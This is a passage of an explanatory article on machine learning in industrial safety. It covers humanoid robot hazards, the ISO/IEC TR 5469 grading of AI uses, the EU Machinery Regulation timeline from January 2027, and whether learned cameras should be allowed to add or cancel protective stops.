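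In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues reviewed 92 papers and found that factories use AI mainly to assist with tasks that are not safety-critical, though there is a clear trend towards safety-critical ones. They also expect software updates to become frequent in flexible factories, where one update can change what a whole production line does. Engineers would then have to repeat the risk assessment before every update, and they still do most of it by hand.

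### Mobile robots and humanoids

Driverless trucks in warehouses follow the same pattern. Navigation software, which may use machine learning, chooses the route, and a certified laser scanner stops the truck if anything enters a zone in front of it. The zone grows with the truck's speed. A typical scanner measures in one horizontal plane near the floor, so it can miss a load that sticks out from a shelf at chest height.

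This arrangement is harder to apply to the newest robots. A vision-language-action model is a large network that receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and produces the robot's movements. Developers use such models for tabletop arms and humanoids. The models are attractive because one robot can take on many tasks, but the Machinery Regulation prohibits a machine with "self-evolving" control from acting beyond "its defined task and movement space". Engineers can define a humanoid's movement space with a fence, but defining its task is much harder because people buy the machine for its ability to accept new tasks.

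A humanoid also has no simple safe state. If someone cuts the power, it falls over. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples like a rigid pole hits the floor with its head moving at about 7 m/s, which is 28 times the reduced speed limit for industrial robots. Three entries from a possible hazard list show what this does to the usual safeguards:

| Hazard | Why the usual safeguard falls short | Candidate safeguard |
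|---|---|---|
| Robot falls towards a worker | An emergency stop removes its balance | Crouch before the power goes off; keep people farther away than the robot can fall |
| Robot carries a hot or sharp part towards a worker after a vague instruction | Speed and force may both be within limits | Restrict which objects the robot can reach |
| Robot walks out of its work area | It has no fixed base | Fence, or a separate position monitor that makes the robot crouch |

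The crouch in the first row requires the balance controller to keep working during an emergency, so the controller becomes part of the safety function. If the controller is learned, engineers can no longer keep machine learning out of the safety function.

Existing standards do not cover this. An IEEE (2025) report on humanoid standards found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being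 built*, so publication would be in about mid-2028.

Meanwhile, companies mostly keep people away from their robots. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, which had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025, works in an area separated from staff. Figure, another American maker, reported in the same month that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours of operation. Even if no one was injured in that time, the rule used above would exclude only injury rates higher than about one per 400 hours. Also in November, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, claiming to have been fired after warning that the robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure denies this and says the dismissal was for poor performance.

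Published hazard analyses of such robots are scarce. The failure table for training processes by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues covers humanoids but concentrates on development errors. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate situations in which a robot could do harm, then tested whether language models' judgements of them matched people's. With the best combination of model and written rules, they matched 84.3% of the time. The injury reports are a good source of hazards that engineers might not think of, but the test measured judgements in text, and a robot that judges correctly can still move badly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, discussed earlier, for example, moving the camera was enough to make robot arms fail many of their usual tasks.

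### Grading the use and the technology

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives engineers a vocabulary for these differences. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It grades each use by how directly the AI can affect safety. The examples here are illustrative:

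| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; can make its decisions automatically | Learned camera that stops the arm for people |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; cannot make its decisions | Learned check that reports a dirty scanner lens |
| B1 | Used only in development; can make decisions about the function automatically | Tool that writes trip logic |
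| B2 | Used only in development; cannot make such decisions | Tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Reactor controller that makes the trip act more often |
| D | Outside and sufficiently separated, with no effect on it | Software that predicts next month's orders |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology under existing safety standards. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods to achieve them. No such set of methods is known for Class III. A small decision tree that people can read might be Class I, while a large network that turns images and words into movements is hard to place anywhere but Class III.

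The two scales are more useful together. A Class III model at level D needs no special safety treatment, but the same model at level A1 has no accepted route to approval. The distinction between C and D is probably the most valuable for plants, because a team must prove that its controller does not affect the trip. The controller in the reactor example would fail that test. Class II is the weak point, because a team has to argue that its chosen methods suffice, and two assessors could easily disagree.

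TR 5469 contains only guidance. According to Nemko, a testing company, it is a foundation for the planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part of that specification includes the same three uses of AI in its scope. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry.

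### What applies from January 2027

The rules for robots and machinery are changing faster than the standards that explain how to meet them:

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Published in February 2025; recognised under the old EU Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Regulation | Not yet in place; due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

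A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave ISO 10218 this status, but it also repeals the whole list of recognised standards when the Directive ends. The presumption under the Directive therefore lasts only four and a half months, and robot makers need the standard to be listed separately under the new Regulation to have the same presumption afterwards.

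The Regulation requires third-party assessment of learned safety components. A summary by the European Parliament lists six product categories that need such assessment, two of which concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the category includes a person detector that stops learning before sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because the detector's behaviour came from training and is hard to predict whether or not training continues. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this reading, but the reading also fits the concern in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning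 before a product goes on sale. However, the Regulation refers to a "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of behaviour over a machine's life, which are poor descriptions of a detector that no longer learns. IBF Solutions reports that one of the groups preparing the official guide is working on AI-powered safety functions, so the guide may answer the question.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the AI Act's full regime for high-risk AI, to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, describes the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late and long-contentious amendment. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the protection will move to another law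 rather than disappear. However, the deadline for the AI requirements falls about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, the Regulation's general safety requirements apply, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no recognised standards on AI exist under it yet.

The July law also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Software used only to optimise performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned path planner that shortens a robot's cycle is hard to classify because its purpose is speed, but a bad path could make the arm hit someone if nothing else stopped it. The text leaves unclear whether an independent protective stop would exclude the planner from the definition. TR 5469's distinction between levels C and D would be a sensible way to decide.

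### Should a learned component protect people?

Engineers who keep machine learning out of safety functions can cite every plant deployment described above, as well as current research. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must allow for this, and Morozov and colleagues call the reliability analysis of AI "an entirely open question". By contrast, a laser scanner detects a person whether they wear an orange vest, a grey suit or reflective strips, because it measures distance and does not classify anything.

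The case for allowing machine learning inside the safety function starts with the limits of scanners. A scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the arm stops for both, and frequent stops tempt staff to bypass the device. It may also miss a hand that reaches over its beam. Lindhout and Reniers (2025), in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors*, observe that some sensors have become safety-critical because people and robots now share workspaces, and that designers lack guidance on arranging sensors to observe people. Certified 3D cameras that measure distance without learning overcome some of the scanner's limits, but they also cannot tell a person from a pallet of the same size.

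Much depends on what the learned component may do. Suppose that in 10,000 approaches a scanner misses 20 people and a learned camera misses 100, and that both miss the same person twice:

| Arrangement | People missed |
|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 20 |
| Camera alone | 100 |
| Either one can stop the arm | 2 |
| Camera can cancel the scanner's stop | 118 |

The same two sensors can give a result ten times better or six times worse than the scanner alone, depending on whether the camera can only add stops or can cancel them. The errors of a camera that can only add stops mostly waste production time, but a camera that can cancel a stop because it has classified the object as a pallet can injure someone when it is wrong. Only the second arrangement saves money, since it lets the arm keep working next to pallets. It seems reasonable to permit cameras that only add stops now and to demand much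 stronger evidence for those that can cancel them. The Machinery Regulation does not make this distinction. Both cameras ensure a safety function, so on Intertek's reading both need third-party assessment, which may discourage a manufacturer from adding a camera that could only help.

Accident records cannot yet settle the argument. Layne (2023) identified 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a stationary robot struck the worker while operating under its own power. Few industrial robots had learned controllers during that period. In November 2023, a robot in a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a worker who was inspecting it, and press reports attributed the death to a failure to distinguish him from a box. The reports did not establish whether the recognition system used machine learning, so it is unclear which side, if either,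 the case supports.

Better records will take years. The European Commission (2025) told an expert group that EU countries had to submit machinery accident data by 20 July 2025 and then every five years. The first submission that can include machines sold under the new Regulation is therefore due in 2030. The Regulation will require machines with self-evolving control to log their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that authorities can check conformity on request. Engineers choosing between a scanner and a camera that uses machine learning will not be able to learn from near misses in other factories unless someone publishes the findings.
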